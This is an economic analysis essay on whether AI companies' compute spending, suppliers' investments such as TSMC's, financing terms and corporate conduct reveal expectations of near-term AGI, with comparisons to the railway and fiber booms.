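A server bought in December 2026 with a six-year life will stay on the books until December 2032, well past the dates by which Amodei expects the "country of geniuses" and trillions of dollars in revenue. Faster progress can make an old chip worth either less or more, so the six-year life doesn't necessarily mean that the buyer expects slow progress.

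Suppose each year's new chips do 40% more work per dollar. If the work stays equally valuable, a six-year-old chip will rent for 13% of what it did when new. But better AI models can run on old chips too. If they made each unit of computing 40% more valuable every year, the old chip's rent wouldn't fall at all. A company that gives its chips a six-year life is therefore assuming that the value of computing won't fall so far behind the improvement in chips that the machines become worthless to their owner before 2033.

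A leader who expects AGI in 2028 could easily believe that chips will stay useful for six years. That assumption would fail if AI quickly designed far better chips and factories could produce enough of them to replace the old ones. Even then, any new factories would take years to build, so the old chips would probably stay in use for most of the six years.

Lenders have more reason than accountants to estimate a chip's useful life correctly, because they lose money if the chips become worthless too soon. The senior lenders behind Anthropic's TPUs wanted Broadcom's guarantee as well as the chips, even though the leases last only five years. A company sure that its chips would hold their value for six years could offer lenders a similar guarantee on their resale price in the fifth year. Unlike an estimate in its accounts, that guarantee would cost the company money if the chips lost value sooner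 than it expected.

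## What chip suppliers' own investments show

TSMC, which manufactures most advanced AI chips, needs two to three years to build a factory and many more to earn back the cost, while Microsoft can slow its chip purchases at short notice. If AI companies' forecasts prove too high, TSMC will own factories it can't fully use. Its investments are therefore a possible check on those forecasts, because its managers would lose money if they believed their customers too readily.

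### How much TSMC is spending

TSMC (2026) told investors in January that it had spent $29.8 billion on capital investment in 2024 and $40.9 billion in 2025. It has raised its spending plans repeatedly since mid-2025. The 2025 guidance in the table comes from VectorShift's *2025 q3 summary*, and the July 2026 figures come from TSMC's *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026).

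| When stated | Planned capital spending | Forecast yearly growth in AI chip revenue, 2024–2029 |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-2025 | $38–42 billion for 2025 | Mid-40s percent |
| October 2025 | $40–42 billion for 2025 | Slightly above the mid-40s |
| January 2026 | $52–56 billion for 2026 | Mid-to-high 50s |
| July 2026 | $60–64 billion for 2026 | "Stronger," with no figure |

TSMC's AI chip revenue would be 6.4 times as large in 2029 as in 2024 if it grew 45% a year, and 9.2 times as large if it grew 56% a year.

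The July increase surprised analysts, who had expected $53.6 billion (S&P Global, 2026). TSMC's chief executive, C. C. Wei, attributed the increase mainly to rising demand but also to higher prices for manufacturing tools, so some of the extra money buys no extra capacity. TSMC kept the same range in October. Analysts' forecasts for 2027 range from $75 billion to $90 billion (张, 2026).

TSMC's capital spending has grown roughly in line with its revenue since 2024. It was 33% of revenue in 2024 and 34% in 2025, and will be about 35% in 2026 if revenue grows about 44%, to roughly $176 billion, as the company expects. A company with no view about AGI that reinvested a third of its revenue each year would spend almost the same amounts over these three years. The share was higher in 2021, during the pandemic chip shortage, when TSMC spent more than half of its revenue.

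TSMC can also easily pay for its expansion. In the third quarter of 2026, its operations generated about twice as much cash as it spent on capital investment, while Amazon, Alphabet and Meta had negative free cash flow. A mistaken investment would cost TSMC less than the long payback period suggests, especially since it can convert tools from one generation of chips to another. It still uses manufacturing processes from around 2000, and the power-management chips it makes with them are now also scarce because AI data centers need so many.

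### What the growth forecast implies about AI

TSMC forecasts much slower growth than the path Amodei sketched for the industry, in which yearly construction grows about 24-fold between 2026 and 2029. At 56% a year, TSMC's AI chip revenue would grow only 3.8-fold over those three years. Revenue and gigawatts built needn't grow at the same rate, and TSMC now expects faster growth than it did in January, but neither comes close to explaining a sixfold gap. Amodei's path would require a much larger expansion than any TSMC has announced, and TSMC would have to start most of the factories for 2029 by early 2027.

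TSMC's forecast fits Amodei's more modest prediction better. In 2025, TSMC earned about $22 billion in revenue from AI chips, while Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta spent $413 billion on capital investment. That is roughly $19 for each dollar of TSMC's AI revenue. At 56% annual growth, TSMC's AI revenue would reach about $130 billion in 2029. If the ratio stayed the same, capital spending would be around $2.4 trillion that year. Companies would need trillions of dollars in AI revenue to justify that spending, and Amodei expects revenue of that size by 2030. But TSMC could make this forecast without having any view on AGI.

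TSMC's promises to invest in the United States are weaker evidence. In July it raised its planned investment in Arizona by $100 billion to $265 billion, and on December 4 it announced another $100 billion, as Deutscher (2026) reported in *TSMC to invest $100B more in US chip infrastructure*. Wei said in July that the schedule would depend on the market and customers' needs. TSMC also has political reasons to announce large American investments, and President Trump attended the December ceremony.

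TSMC normally stops adding capacity for a generation of chips once it reaches its target, but it is building several extra factories for its 3-nanometer chips, which entered production in 2022. In October it added one more in Taiwan, due to start production in the first half of 2028. Departing from a long-standing practice is better evidence of unusual expectations than spending a usual share of revenue, but TSMC may simply expect today's customers to still be short of chips in 2028.

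### How Wei checks his customers' forecasts

In January, an analyst asked Wei whether AI demand was real. Wei said he was "very nervous about it" too, because investing $52–56 billion carelessly would be a disaster for TSMC. He had spent three or four months questioning his customers, mainly chip designers, and their customers, the cloud companies. The cloud companies showed him evidence that AI was helping their businesses, and he checked that they could afford their plans. He also looked into the supply of power, turbines, server racks and cooling. The cloud companies told him they had been planning their power supply for five or six years and that TSMC's chips were the bottleneck.

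By July, Wei was explaining why he didn't build everything that customers requested. He believed each of them was telling the truth, but "all the truth together is not a truth." Honest forecasts can overstate total demand if companies expect to win the same business. Suppose three AI developers each expect to win half of a market and order chips accordingly. Their orders will total 150% of what the market needs, even if all three are right about its size. A supplier that sees all three orders can correct for this, but a single developer can't.

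TSMC has also begun sending its own teams to inspect the construction and power supply of American data centers, so that its chips don't end up in storage. It said in October that the results so far were good. ServerNews' *TSMC направляет «разведчиков» в США* (2026) cites a June report that builders had started building only half of the American data centers due to open in 2026.

These checks test whether customers will be able to use the chips they have ordered for the next year or two. The factories TSMC is starting now will mostly add supply in 2028 and 2029, and many of the data centers that will need those chips don't exist yet, so Wei has to rely on judgment for that period. In July he expected strong demand until about 2029 or 2030, possibly with a dip along the way. In January, when asked whether the chip industry could have three to five good years in a row, he said he did not know.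 His evidence was also about ordinary business. One cloud company told him AI had helped its social media service, and TSMC's own factories had become 1–2% more productive.

### Whether TSMC has held back the buildout

TSMC expanded more slowly than its customers wanted. Its capital spending was about $30 billion in both 2023 and 2024, while the four large cloud companies increased theirs by 62% in 2024. Because factories take years to build, TSMC's slow expansion limits how many chips the industry can get in 2026 and 2027. C.C. Wei, TSMC's CEO, said that the money the company spends in 2026 will add almost no output that year and only a little in 2027. Until the new capacity is ready, TSMC has to get more output from its existing factories.

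Wei said in June that TSMC was "trying not to become the bottleneck," according to Wang (2026), in *TSMC says AI demand affecting supply*. On a July call, he said the company's capacity for advanced packaging, which joins processors and memory into one unit, was so tight that it limited customers' growth, and he welcomed competitors' packaging. Packaging, testing and related work receive 10–20% of the 2026 budget, or about $6–12 billion. An analyst on the same call suggested that customers wanted 30–50% more of the most advanced chips than TSMC could make. Wei gave no number but called the gap very big. In October he said he couldn't tell whether it would widen or narrow because customers kept raising their requests, according to 郑 (2026), in *台积电季度净利润创新高*.

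TSMC's forecasts have also been too low. In January it expected total revenue to grow by about 25% a year from 2024 to 2029. After growth of 36% in 2025 and about 44% in 2026, it would meet that forecast even if growth then fell to 16% a year.

This caution can be sensible for TSMC even if its customers would prefer more capacity, because a customer that can't get chips from TSMC has few other places to go and will often wait. TSMC keeps about 66 cents of each dollar of sales after manufacturing costs, including the wear on its factories. If it lost every sale it couldn't fill, then under the newsvendor formula it would make the most profit by building enough to meet demand with 66% probability, which is well above its median forecast. If three-quarters of the unfilled orders come back later at the same profit, that probability drops to about 33%, and the most profitable amount to build is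 below the median forecast.

That reasoning is weaker when customers have alternatives. Intel and Samsung are competing for TSMC's customers, and Elon Musk's companies are planning a chip factory called Terafab. TSMC said in October that it didn't want to leave business to others, and it is discussing whether it could operate Terafab's capacity. Some of the faster expansion may therefore reflect competition rather than greater confidence in AI.

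More chips would not necessarily have meant more working computers, either. On September 2, Hock Tan, Broadcom's chief executive, told analysts that the company could "ship significantly more" but wondered whether customers would install the chips on time. He had limited Broadcom's forecast because of the availability of both sites and supplies, as Millward (2026) reported in *Broadcom Q3 Results*. TSMC's caution is one of several limits on the buildout, so outsiders can't assume that a developer's failure to get more chips in 2026 was a choice.

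### Why memory makers fear a glut

Memory makers have stronger reasons for caution because their products are more interchangeable, so prices fall quickly when supply exceeds demand. During a shortage, high prices make each maker want to expand, and the new factories open at about the same time, often after customers have stocked up. In 2023, after the pandemic boom, SK Hynix had an operating loss of 7.7 trillion won, about $6 billion. Micron's manufacturing costs exceeded its sales that fiscal year, and it cut its investment by more than a third.

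By July 2026, the shortage was so profitable for memory makers that Wei joked that he envied one company's 86% gross margin. Under the newsvendor formula, a company with that margin would build enough capacity to meet far more than its median forecast of demand, but the formula assumes a fixed price. If all the memory makers followed it, the price and the margin would collapse.

Memory makers have also revised their forecasts upward. Micron invested $13.8 billion in the year to August 2025, and that December it raised its plan for the year to August 2026 from $18 billion to about $20 billion. It expected the market for high-bandwidth memory to grow about 40% a year, from $35 billion in 2025 to $100 billion in 2028. A year earlier, it had expected the market to reach $100 billion in 2030. SK Hynix forecast in August 2025 that the AI memory market would grow 30% a year until 2030. Samsung's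 total investment is harder to interpret because it also makes processors, phones and screens.

A two-year change in when a market is forecast to reach $100 billion doesn't show that anyone's AGI timeline changed by two years. Higher memory prices enlarge the market even if no one builds more computers, and memory makers would have raised their forecasts in response to the cloud companies' orders whatever they thought about AGI.

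### Lithography machines and gas turbines

TSMC and the memory makers depend on ASML, whose lithography machines print the finest patterns on chips. In November 2024, ASML forecast that its sales would grow from about €28 billion that year to €44–60 billion in 2030, or 8–13% a year. That is much slower than TSMC's forecast for AI chips, partly because ASML also sells machines for every other kind of advanced chip. According to an analyst on TSMC's earnings call, ASML announced in July 2026 that it would expand its 2028 capacity to build its most advanced type of machine. ASML's own capital spending is a weak indicator of demand, since it buys most of a machine's parts from other companies.

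Gas turbine makers are expanding more cautiously. In December 2025, GE Vernova, the largest American maker, expected to produce 20 gigawatts of turbines a year by mid-2026 and 24 gigawatts by 2028, a 20% increase in two years. TSMC, by comparison, plans to more than double its annual output of 2-nanometer chips in 2027. By December 2025, GE Vernova's customers had ordered or reserved about 80 gigawatts of turbines, four years of output at the mid-2026 rate. GE sold huge numbers of turbines around 2000, then saw orders collapse when American power companies found they had built too many plants.

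GE Vernova can sell turbines to any utility that needs electricity, so its orders are poor evidence of anyone's expectations for AI. Its decision not to build much faster is better evidence, but only of its own managers' expectations. They don't think today's demand, from data centers and everyone else, is certain enough to justify it.

### Counting one forecast several times

Suppliers' investments are a useful check on AI companies' forecasts only if they rest on something besides those forecasts, which can be hard to determine. On its September earnings call, Broadcom disclosed that Anthropic would need 5 gigawatts of computing from it in 2027 and 10 gigawatts in 2028, according to Peterson (2026), in *Anthropic*. To supply it, Broadcom has to reserve manufacturing and packaging at TSMC and obtain memory. TSMC may then order machines from ASML. All of these steps can follow from a single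 judgment by Anthropic's leaders about how much computing they will need.

The forecast also reaches lenders and analysts. Epoch AI reports that Broadcom and the investment firms Apollo and Blackstone want to finance more than 20 gigawatts of computing capacity for AI developers, including Anthropic and OpenAI, through 2028. Peterson combines Broadcom's figures with Anthropic's other deals to estimate that Anthropic will grow from 2 gigawatts at the start of 2026 to more than 30 by the end of the decade. Assuming there is enough demand, he estimates that 7 gigawatts could bring in more than $200 billion of revenue a year. He derived this figure partly from the computing Anthropic plans to buy, and Anthropic plans its purchases around the revenue it expects, so the figure is not independent support for Anthropic's own projection of $190–200 billion in 2028.

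It is also unclear from the disclosure how much Anthropic must buy. If the 10 gigawatts in 2028 includes the 5 from 2027, renting it would cost $100–150 billion a year at Amodei's prices, in line with the roughly $117 billion a year that Anthropic owes from late 2027 to 2030. If the two figures are separate deliveries, renting all 15 gigawatts would cost $150–225 billion a year, and Broadcom's forecast would include a lot of computing that Anthropic can still decline.

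Nvidia backs the forecasts it gives suppliers with commitments to buy. At the end of October 2025 it had $50.3 billion of supply commitments, mostly promises to buy components and reserve manufacturing capacity. These let suppliers expand with less risk, because Nvidia has to pay even if its own customers order less than it expects. Memory makers get similar protection when customers pay in advance or sign contracts for several years. A memory maker that builds a factory because of such a deal with Nvidia is relying on Nvidia's forecast and ability to pay, and Nvidia's forecast depends on what OpenAI, Anthropic and the cloud companies say they will buy.

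Some suppliers also have a direct stake in their customers' success. Broadcom bears part of the risk on Anthropic's chip leases, and Nvidia has guaranteed rent on OpenAI's campus in Ohio. TSMC is more independent. Wei said in July that the company does not finance or invest in its customers or its customers' customers.

Even TSMC's plan starts from its customers' requests, so an observer who has already counted Anthropic's, Microsoft's and Nvidia's orders shouldn't treat TSMC's new factories as fully independent evidence for rapid progress in AI. TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, adds his own judgment when he decides how far to cut those requests before building. TSMC doesn't publish that figure, and it would be hard to interpret anyway. Wei would cut the requests if he doubted AI's progress, but also if he believed in it and thought three developers had ordered chips to serve the same customers.

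## Telling AGI expectations from demand, rivalry and easy money

An AI company leader who doesn't expect AGI soon can still have good reasons to buy record amounts of computing. Customers may be waiting for it, a rival may be about to buy it, or lenders may be offering easy terms. Each explanation has serious defenders and leads to predictions that outsiders can check against what companies did in 2025 and 2026.

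### The case for each explanation

David Cahn, a partner at the venture capital firm Sequoia Capital, makes the boldest argument that the spending shows a belief in AGI. In *AI CapEx Now Hinges on Deus ex machina* (2025), he noted that companies were talking about building 100 or even 250 gigawatts of data centers. At Epoch AI's figure for the cost per gigawatt, building 250 gigawatts would cost $9.5 trillion. Cahn wrote that "nothing short of AGI" could justify such investments. He thought that Microsoft and Amazon were mostly trying to get more people to use existing models, but that only a pursuit of AGI could explain the plans of AI developers, Oracle, Meta and CoreWeave.

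Cahn also thought that leading researchers were predicting later dates for AGI while the spending rose. If so, something other than timelines was driving at least part of the spending, which weakens his argument.

One reader replied to Cahn with a case for ordinary demand. If AI agents that fall well short of AGI cut the world's $55 trillion wage bill by 1% and raised its $110 trillion of output by 3%, the gain would be about $3.9 trillion a year. Customers would keep much of that, but AI companies could earn a great deal from the rest. Sales since then have strengthened this argument. OpenAI and Anthropic's combined annualized revenue rose from about $17 billion when Cahn wrote to nearly $120 billion by the fall of 2026.

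Cahn had earlier made the best-known case for rivalry, in Sequoia Capital's *The Game Theory of AI CapEx*. He asked readers to imagine owning the world's only AI company and being certain that AI would matter as much as the internet. He thought they would still build slowly, because a data center designed today may not suit the models of three years from now. They would wait for some revenue, see how liquid cooling performed and put power plants in the right places. Real companies hurry, he argued, because they have competitors. Amazon, Microsoft and Google were defending a $250 billion cloud market, and any land, power or labor that one passed up could go to another.

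The thought experiment shows that competition makes companies move faster, but not how much faster. A company with no rivals would also hurry if each year of delay cost it a year of large profits. A landlord with a customer waiting gains about $4 billion per gigawatt by opening a year sooner, whether or not it has a rival.

Matt Brill, who manages corporate bond investments at Invesco, suggests in *Who pays for the AI revolution?* (Brill, 2026) that credit may determine the pace of AI. On the strongest version of this view, companies build whatever lenders and suppliers will pay for, and their own forecasts matter much less.

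### Why a race leads to overspending

Economists were studying races for a single prize long before the AI boom. *Uncertainty, Industrial Structure, and the Speed of R&D* (Dasgupta and Stiglitz, 1980) found that competition in research can push innovation beyond what is best for society, and that companies may research too fast while taking too few risks.

A simple example shows how competitors can spend more than is worthwhile for them as a group. Three companies compete for a market that will earn the winner $300 billion, and each company's chance of winning equals its share of the total spending. If a company spends x and its two rivals together spend X, its expected profit in billions of dollars is:

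300 × x / (x + X) − x

Each company keeps spending until another dollar adds only a dollar to its expected winnings. When all three do this, each spends two-ninths of the prize, or $67 billion, and together they spend $200 billion. If they all cut their spending by 90%, each would still have a one-in-three chance of winning, and together they would save $180 billion. But a company that made the cut alone would have only a 5% chance.

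Some of the extra spending is useful. *Rivalry and the Excessive Allocation of Resources to Research* points out that duplicated research makes it more likely that somebody succeeds, although competitors may still duplicate too much.

The $300 billion prize in the example could be AGI, but it could equally be business from ordinary cloud customers over the next decade, so evidence that companies are racing doesn't show that they are racing to AGI.

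Spending driven by rivalry can also look like the result of easy money. In a model from *Janus-Faced Technological Progress and the Arms Race in the Education of Humans* (2026), the returns to a more skilled AI rise so steeply that companies invest as much as they can raise, and most of them end up worse off. If real companies behaved this way, their spending would rise and fall with the supply of credit even though rivalry was the motive.

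### When a small chance of AGI is enough

A leader who fears that a rival will reach AGI first must think AGI might be near. But as with Zuckerberg's case for building early, the chance doesn't have to be large to justify spending more. In Wachter and Wachter's model, a 50% chance of another 2.7-fold productivity gain next year would lead a company to want about 80% more capital than if it expected no gain. So would a 7% chance of a 22-fold gain, which is roughly the gain from Amodei's "country of geniuses."

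A chief executive who puts the chance of AGI next year at 7% would normally say that they don't expect it, and might describe their spending as insurance against falling behind. But they should want as much computing as someone who thinks a smaller advance is about 50% likely. Expecting AGI and fearing that a rival will get it can therefore be the same calculation with different probabilities.

Contract terms can help distinguish a leader who sees a 7% chance of AGI from one who is nearly certain of it, because the first should be willing to pay more for cancellation rights and short leases.

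### Where easy money could come from

Suppliers provide some of the money that AI developers spend on computing. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026) describes how a cloud company buys shares in an AI developer, which then spends the money on that company's cloud. Suppose the cloud company invests $10 billion and the developer spends all of it on computing that costs $6 billion to supply. The cloud company reports $10 billion of sales and gets the shares for a net cost of $6 billion, so it can expect a profit even if it thinks they are worth only $7 billion. This works only if the computers would otherwise have stood idle, because during a shortage the cloud company could have sold the same computing to someone else for cash.

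Circular deals like this can make demand look stronger than it is, but they are too small to explain most of the recent orders. Google and Amazon may invest another $35 billion in Anthropic, and Broadcom may lend it $42 billion. That $77 billion is about 17% of the obligations Anthropic expects to incur by the end of 2030. Nvidia's planned investment in OpenAI shrank from $100 billion to $30 billion, but OpenAI later raised its projected spending on computing. Suppliers' guarantees may matter more than their cash, since some lenders wouldn't have financed the projects without the guarantees.

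Tax breaks also encourage spending. Since 2025, American companies have been able to deduct the full cost of new servers in the first year instead of over the standard six tax years. At a 21% tax rate, and discounting later savings at 10% a year, the change is worth about 3% of the purchase price. That could change a close decision, but it can't explain why spending has multiplied.

Managers may also want their companies to grow beyond the size that is best for shareholders. In 1986 the economist Michael Jensen argued that managers with more cash than good projects tend to spend it on expansion, because running a larger company brings them more power and pay. He thought debt would restrain them, since lenders have to be repaid. His theory fits the cloud companies better in 2024, when they paid for their data centers out of income, than in 2026, when they increasingly have to persuade outside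 investors to provide the money.

### What each explanation predicts

The table shows what an outsider should see if one explanation accounted for most of a company's spending.

| Evidence | AGI soon | Ordinary demand | Fear of rivals | Easy money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use of existing computers | Full, with a large share for research | Full, mostly with paying customers | Some idle, held in reserve | More and more idle |
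| Rents for older chips | High if they are useful for research | High while customers are waiting | Falling once everyone has overbuilt | Falling as new supply arrives |
| A rival cuts back | The company keeps building and may take the rival's sites | It expands to serve the rival's customers | It slows down too | Little change unless lenders also retreat |
| Borrowing costs rise | It pays more and keeps borrowing | It drops projects without customers | It borrows as long as rivals do | It stops building |
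| Revenue disappoints | It protects research computing | It cuts orders | It waits for a rival to cut first | It continues until the money runs out |

In most rows of the table, several explanations make the same prediction, so a single observation rarely does much to distinguish them. A rival's spending cut and a disappointing year are the most useful tests because the predictions differ most in those cases.

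### The record in 2025 and 2026

For most of this period, companies had too few computers. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* found that the price of renting an H100 on a one-year contract rose from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026, and that chips available without a long contract had sold out. By September, an index of hourly H100 rents had reached $3.28, up 22% in a month, as 정 (2026) reported in *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑*. CoreWeave signed contracts that will keep A100 chips from 2020 in use into 2029, according to Tom's Hardware's *CoreWeave proves Nvidia's aging AI GPUs from 2020 can generate profit*.

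Customers in an overbuilt industry wouldn't pay more for four-year-old chips, so these prices count against rivalry or easy money as the whole explanation. But they don't favor AGI expectations over ordinary demand. Ornn's *The Economics of Open-Weight Inference* argues that older chips stay useful because they can cheaply run models that anyone can download, which is an ordinary source of demand. Not every old chip held its value, either. In Sarı's *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index*, the typical posted price for the oldest group of chips fell from $1.77 to $1.06 an hour between October 2024 and November 2026, while the price for the newest group rose from $2.12 to $5.45. This comparison is rough because the selection of chips on offer changed over those two years.

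The shortage may now be easing. At the end of November, The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* described a sudden surplus. About a week earlier, 星島日報 (Sing Tao Daily) had reported that H100 rents were still almost 60% higher than a year before, and that some analysts attributed the rise to tight credit. Companies that can't borrow to buy new chips may rent old ones instead, so high rents don't always mean healthy demand. A few weeks of falling prices can't show whether a glut has begun. If rents keep falling while orders keep rising, ordinary demand will become a much weaker explanation for the orders.

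Microsoft's pause in early 2025 is the nearest thing to a test of how companies respond when a rival cuts back. Meta took over some of the sites Microsoft gave up, and Oracle took much of the OpenAI business Microsoft didn't want. A company building mainly to keep up with Microsoft should have slowed down. Oracle's response fits ordinary demand, since it had a customer to serve, while Meta's fits either a belief in AGI or an attempt to get ahead. But Microsoft's total spending kept rising, so its rivals may have felt just as much pressure as before.

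Another test comes from *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races*, in which a company that falls behind gives up, even if its chances are almost as good as the leader's, unless it can jump ahead. After Llama 4 disappointed developers, Meta spent billions on researchers and put servers in tents, as a company trying to leapfrog its rivals would. *AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms* (2026) finds no comparable jump in Apple's capital spending. Apple doesn't sell cloud computing, so it has less to defend than Amazon or Microsoft, which suggests that rivalry mostly drives companies whose existing business is at stake.

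Credit was easy at first, then became more expensive. *The $50 Billion Week and the Buildout's Debt Challenge* (Moltzen, 2026) puts the debt issued for the buildout at more than $680 billion by October, about five times the 2023 total. *The AI boom is running out of credit* (Blakeley, 2026) reports that yields on the safest data center bonds rose from below 5% at the start of 2026 to nearly 7% in November. Bank analysts think selling such bonds will become much harder as yields approach 8%. Companies kept borrowing anyway, and four of them raised $50 billion and another €15 billion in the week after October 29.

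Wachter and Wachter's model also suggests that easy money can't explain most of the increase in spending. With a 15% required return and 25% depreciation, each dollar of equipment has to earn 40 cents a year. Adding two points to the required return raises that to 42 cents and reduces the amount of equipment a company wants by only about 7%. For easy money alone to explain a 2.7-fold increase in equipment, investors would have to accept a return of about −4% a year. However, the model assumes that any company can borrow at the going rate, and a small cloud company may be unable to borrow at all. Easy money is therefore a better explanation for the newer companies' spending than for Amazon's.

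OpenAI's annualized revenue stalled at about $50 billion this fall, an early test of whether disappointing revenue leads to spending cuts. The company hasn't announced any, but that is weak evidence so far of what its leaders expect, because its contracts would keep most of the spending in place for a while whatever they believed. If OpenAI does cut spending, its choice of what to protect will be more informative. If it kept research computing and gave up capacity for customers, that would suggest its leaders still expect a great deal from future models, although they might also be trying to win back users from Anthropic.

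Ordinary demand best explains the cloud companies' spending, and rivalry helps explain their hurry. Neither fully explains the spending of Meta, which had no outside customers for its largest clusters. A belief that AGI could be near fits Meta's behavior well, but as the arithmetic above shows, Meta might think near-term AGI is unlikely and still spend this much because the payoff would be very large.

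### A worked update

An observer can put numbers on this kind of reasoning, though the ones here are invented for illustration. Suppose she thinks there is a 30% chance that a chief executive expects AGI within three years. She then learns that the company paid a large premium to open a research site a year early, and that it kept all of its research computing after a disappointing year for revenue.

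| What the company did | If the executive expects AGI | If not | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paid to open the research site early | 50% | 20% | 2.5 |
| Kept its research computing | 60% | 30% | 2 |

A 30% chance means odds of 0.3 to 0.7, or 0.43. If the two decisions are independent, the observer multiplies by both ratios:

0.43 × 2.5 × 2 ≈ 2.14

Those odds correspond to a probability of 68%. The first piece of evidence alone would have taken her to 52%.

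Now suppose there is a 20% chance that a chip supplier had offered the company generous financing that it could spend only on research computing. Any executive who received the offer would have opened the site early and kept the computers, whatever they thought about AGI. The figures in the table apply only if there was no such offer. The probability of seeing both decisions becomes:

Expects AGI: 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 44%

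Doesn't: 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.2 × 0.3 ≈ 25%

The combined ratio falls from 5 to about 1.8, and the observer should end at 43%. The first piece of evidence alone would have brought her to 42%. The second adds almost nothing because, once she has seen one decision that the financing could explain, the other is not very surprising.

She would learn more by finding out about the financing than by collecting a third decision of the same kind. If the company's accounts show no such offer, her estimate returns to 68%. If they show one, both decisions stop being evidence and her estimate returns to 30%.

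### Railways and fiber

Many investors in earlier booms lost their money even though they sincerely believed in technologies that did turn out to matter. During Britain's railway mania, railway investment reached about 7% of the country's output in 1847. The network roughly tripled between 1844 and 1850, and Britain used most of it for generations. But railway shares lost about two-thirds of their value between 1845 and 1850, partly because companies had built competing lines that shared the same traffic.

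American telecom companies made a similar mistake with fiber-optic cable in the late 1990s. Executives repeated a claim that internet traffic was doubling every 100 days. It had done so around 1995 and 1996, but then slowed to doubling about once a year. Over three years, the first rate multiplies traffic almost 2,000-fold and the second only eightfold, so a company that planned for the first would expect about 250 times too much traffic. Engineers also learned to send far more data through each fiber, which added capacity without new cable. By 2002 most of the new fiber was unused, and several of its owners, including Global Crossing and WorldCom, were bankrupt. Video and cloud computing later needed much of the fiber.

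All four explanations have counterparts in the fiber boom. Executives expected a transformation, customers really were going online, competitors laid cable along the same routes, and equipment makers lent carriers money to buy their equipment. An outsider in 1999 would have had the same trouble picking out one true motive as an outsider has today.

The AI buildout is already larger relative to the economy than the telecom boom was. Wachter and Wachter estimate that telecom investment peaked at about 1.5% of American GDP, and that the five large technology companies' forecast spending for 2026 equals 2.4%. About three-quarters of that spending goes to AI, according to *Capital Efficiency, Isolation, Risk, and Ruin in Generative AI Inference Serving Infrastructure* (2026), so the AI portion alone would be about 1.8% of GDP. The size of the buildout doesn't prove that companies have overbuilt.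 Wang and Chen (2026) conclude in *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?* that AI is a real technological revolution with bubbles in some parts of the industry, such as speculative data center projects and highly valued private developers. They also conclude that the largest suppliers have profits to support their valuations.

An observer in 1999 could have correctly inferred from telecom spending that many telecom executives expected an enormous increase in traffic. But an observer who also trusted the executives' timing would have expected the increase years too early.

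## Conduct that seems at odds with short timelines

Telecom executives in the 1990s acted as if they believed their traffic forecasts, but critics say AI leaders don't act as if they believe their own forecasts about AGI. If these leaders really expected AGI within a few years, the critics argue, they wouldn't be selling advertisements, listing shares or renting computers to a rival. Such conduct is evidence against a stated timeline only if someone who believed that timeline would probably have acted differently.

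### Advertising in ChatGPT

OpenAI announced in January 2026 that it would put advertisements in ChatGPT, and in February it began testing them on American users of the free version and the cheapest subscription (Axios' *OpenAI tests ads in ChatGPT* (2026)). Sam Altman had described ads as a last resort in 2024. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said he was "a little bit surprised" at how fast OpenAI had moved (Axios' *DeepMind CEO "surprised" OpenAI moved so fast on ads* (2026)). He told Heath (2026), "Maybe they feel they need to make more revenue."

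OpenAI said much the same in milder terms. Fortune (2026) quotes the company as wanting "a diverse revenue model" that would also make AI available to more people. Altman had answered similar criticism in October 2025, after OpenAI released Sora, an app for sharing AI-generated videos. He said the company needed capital and that almost all its research effort was focused on AGI.

OpenAI needs the money, because it expects to burn $45 billion in 2026. Its ad tests reached $100 million of annualized revenue within six weeks, according to a Reuters report cited by Coinlive, and ads now bring in $3 billion a year. OpenAI could have raised the same amount by selling about 0.35% of the company at its spring valuation of $852 billion. But an owner who expects AGI to make OpenAI worth ten times as much would expect those shares to be worth $30 billion eventually. Someone who expects AGI soon therefore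 has more reason to prefer ads to selling shares than someone who doesn't.

Ads would be stronger evidence against a short timeline if they took staff or computing away from research, or if they made money only after the date when AGI was expected. The first $3 billion in ad revenue came quickly. OpenAI's forecast of $100 billion from ads in 2030 is harder to reconcile with its goal of an automated AI researcher by March 2028, but the company can easily drop a forecast.

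The lack of ads at a rival isn't good evidence of a short timeline either. Hassabis had no plans for ads in Google's Gemini assistant, and in May he still expected AGI around 2030, with 2029 now a possibility, according to Axios' *DeepMind CEO* (2026). But Google already earns a lot from ads in its search engine. Anthropic has promised to keep Claude free of ads, though Pixel Envy's *Ads in Artificial Intelligence* doubts this will last. Anthropic sells mainly to businesses, so it has less to gain from ads.

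### Anthropic's share listing

Fortune (2026) reported in June that Anthropic was urging an industry-wide pause in AI development just as it prepared to go public. The company had published *When AI builds itself*, an essay about recursive self-improvement, the point at which an AI system can design and develop its own successor without human help. Anthropic said it hadn't reached that point, but that recursive self-improvement "could come sooner than most institutions are prepared for."

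A founder who expected transformative AI soon would be foolish to sell many of their own shares in 2026, and Anthropic's existing shareholders planned to sell very few. According to Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed two days before the listing, the company was selling 801 million of the 825 million shares on offer. Existing holders were selling the other 24 million, or about 0.13% of the whole company. Insiders usually have to wait several months after a listing before they can sell freely, so what they do in 2027 will be more informative.

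Anthropic's own share sale is harder to explain. The company sold 980 million shares at $83 each, as the Associated Press reported in *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026), raising about $81 billion for 5.4% of the business. If the prospect of far more valuable shares makes selling ads look sensible, it must also make selling shares look worse. Anthropic also didn't need the money immediately, since it already held nearly twice what it owed for the following year.

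However, Anthropic's existing and new cash together cover a little under half of what it expects to owe by the end of 2030. Few other sources could supply $81 billion at once, and some lenders had already refused Anthropic's junior debt. A leader who expected AGI in 2028 might want the money to order computing before rivals did, and one who feared a slump would want it as a reserve, so the sale is at most slight evidence against Amodei's timeline.

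The founders also kept most of their control after going public. A company they own holds a single special share with 50.1% of the votes on most matters, and an independent trust can appoint a majority of the board, so they don't have to worry that outside shareholders will take over just before AGI arrives.

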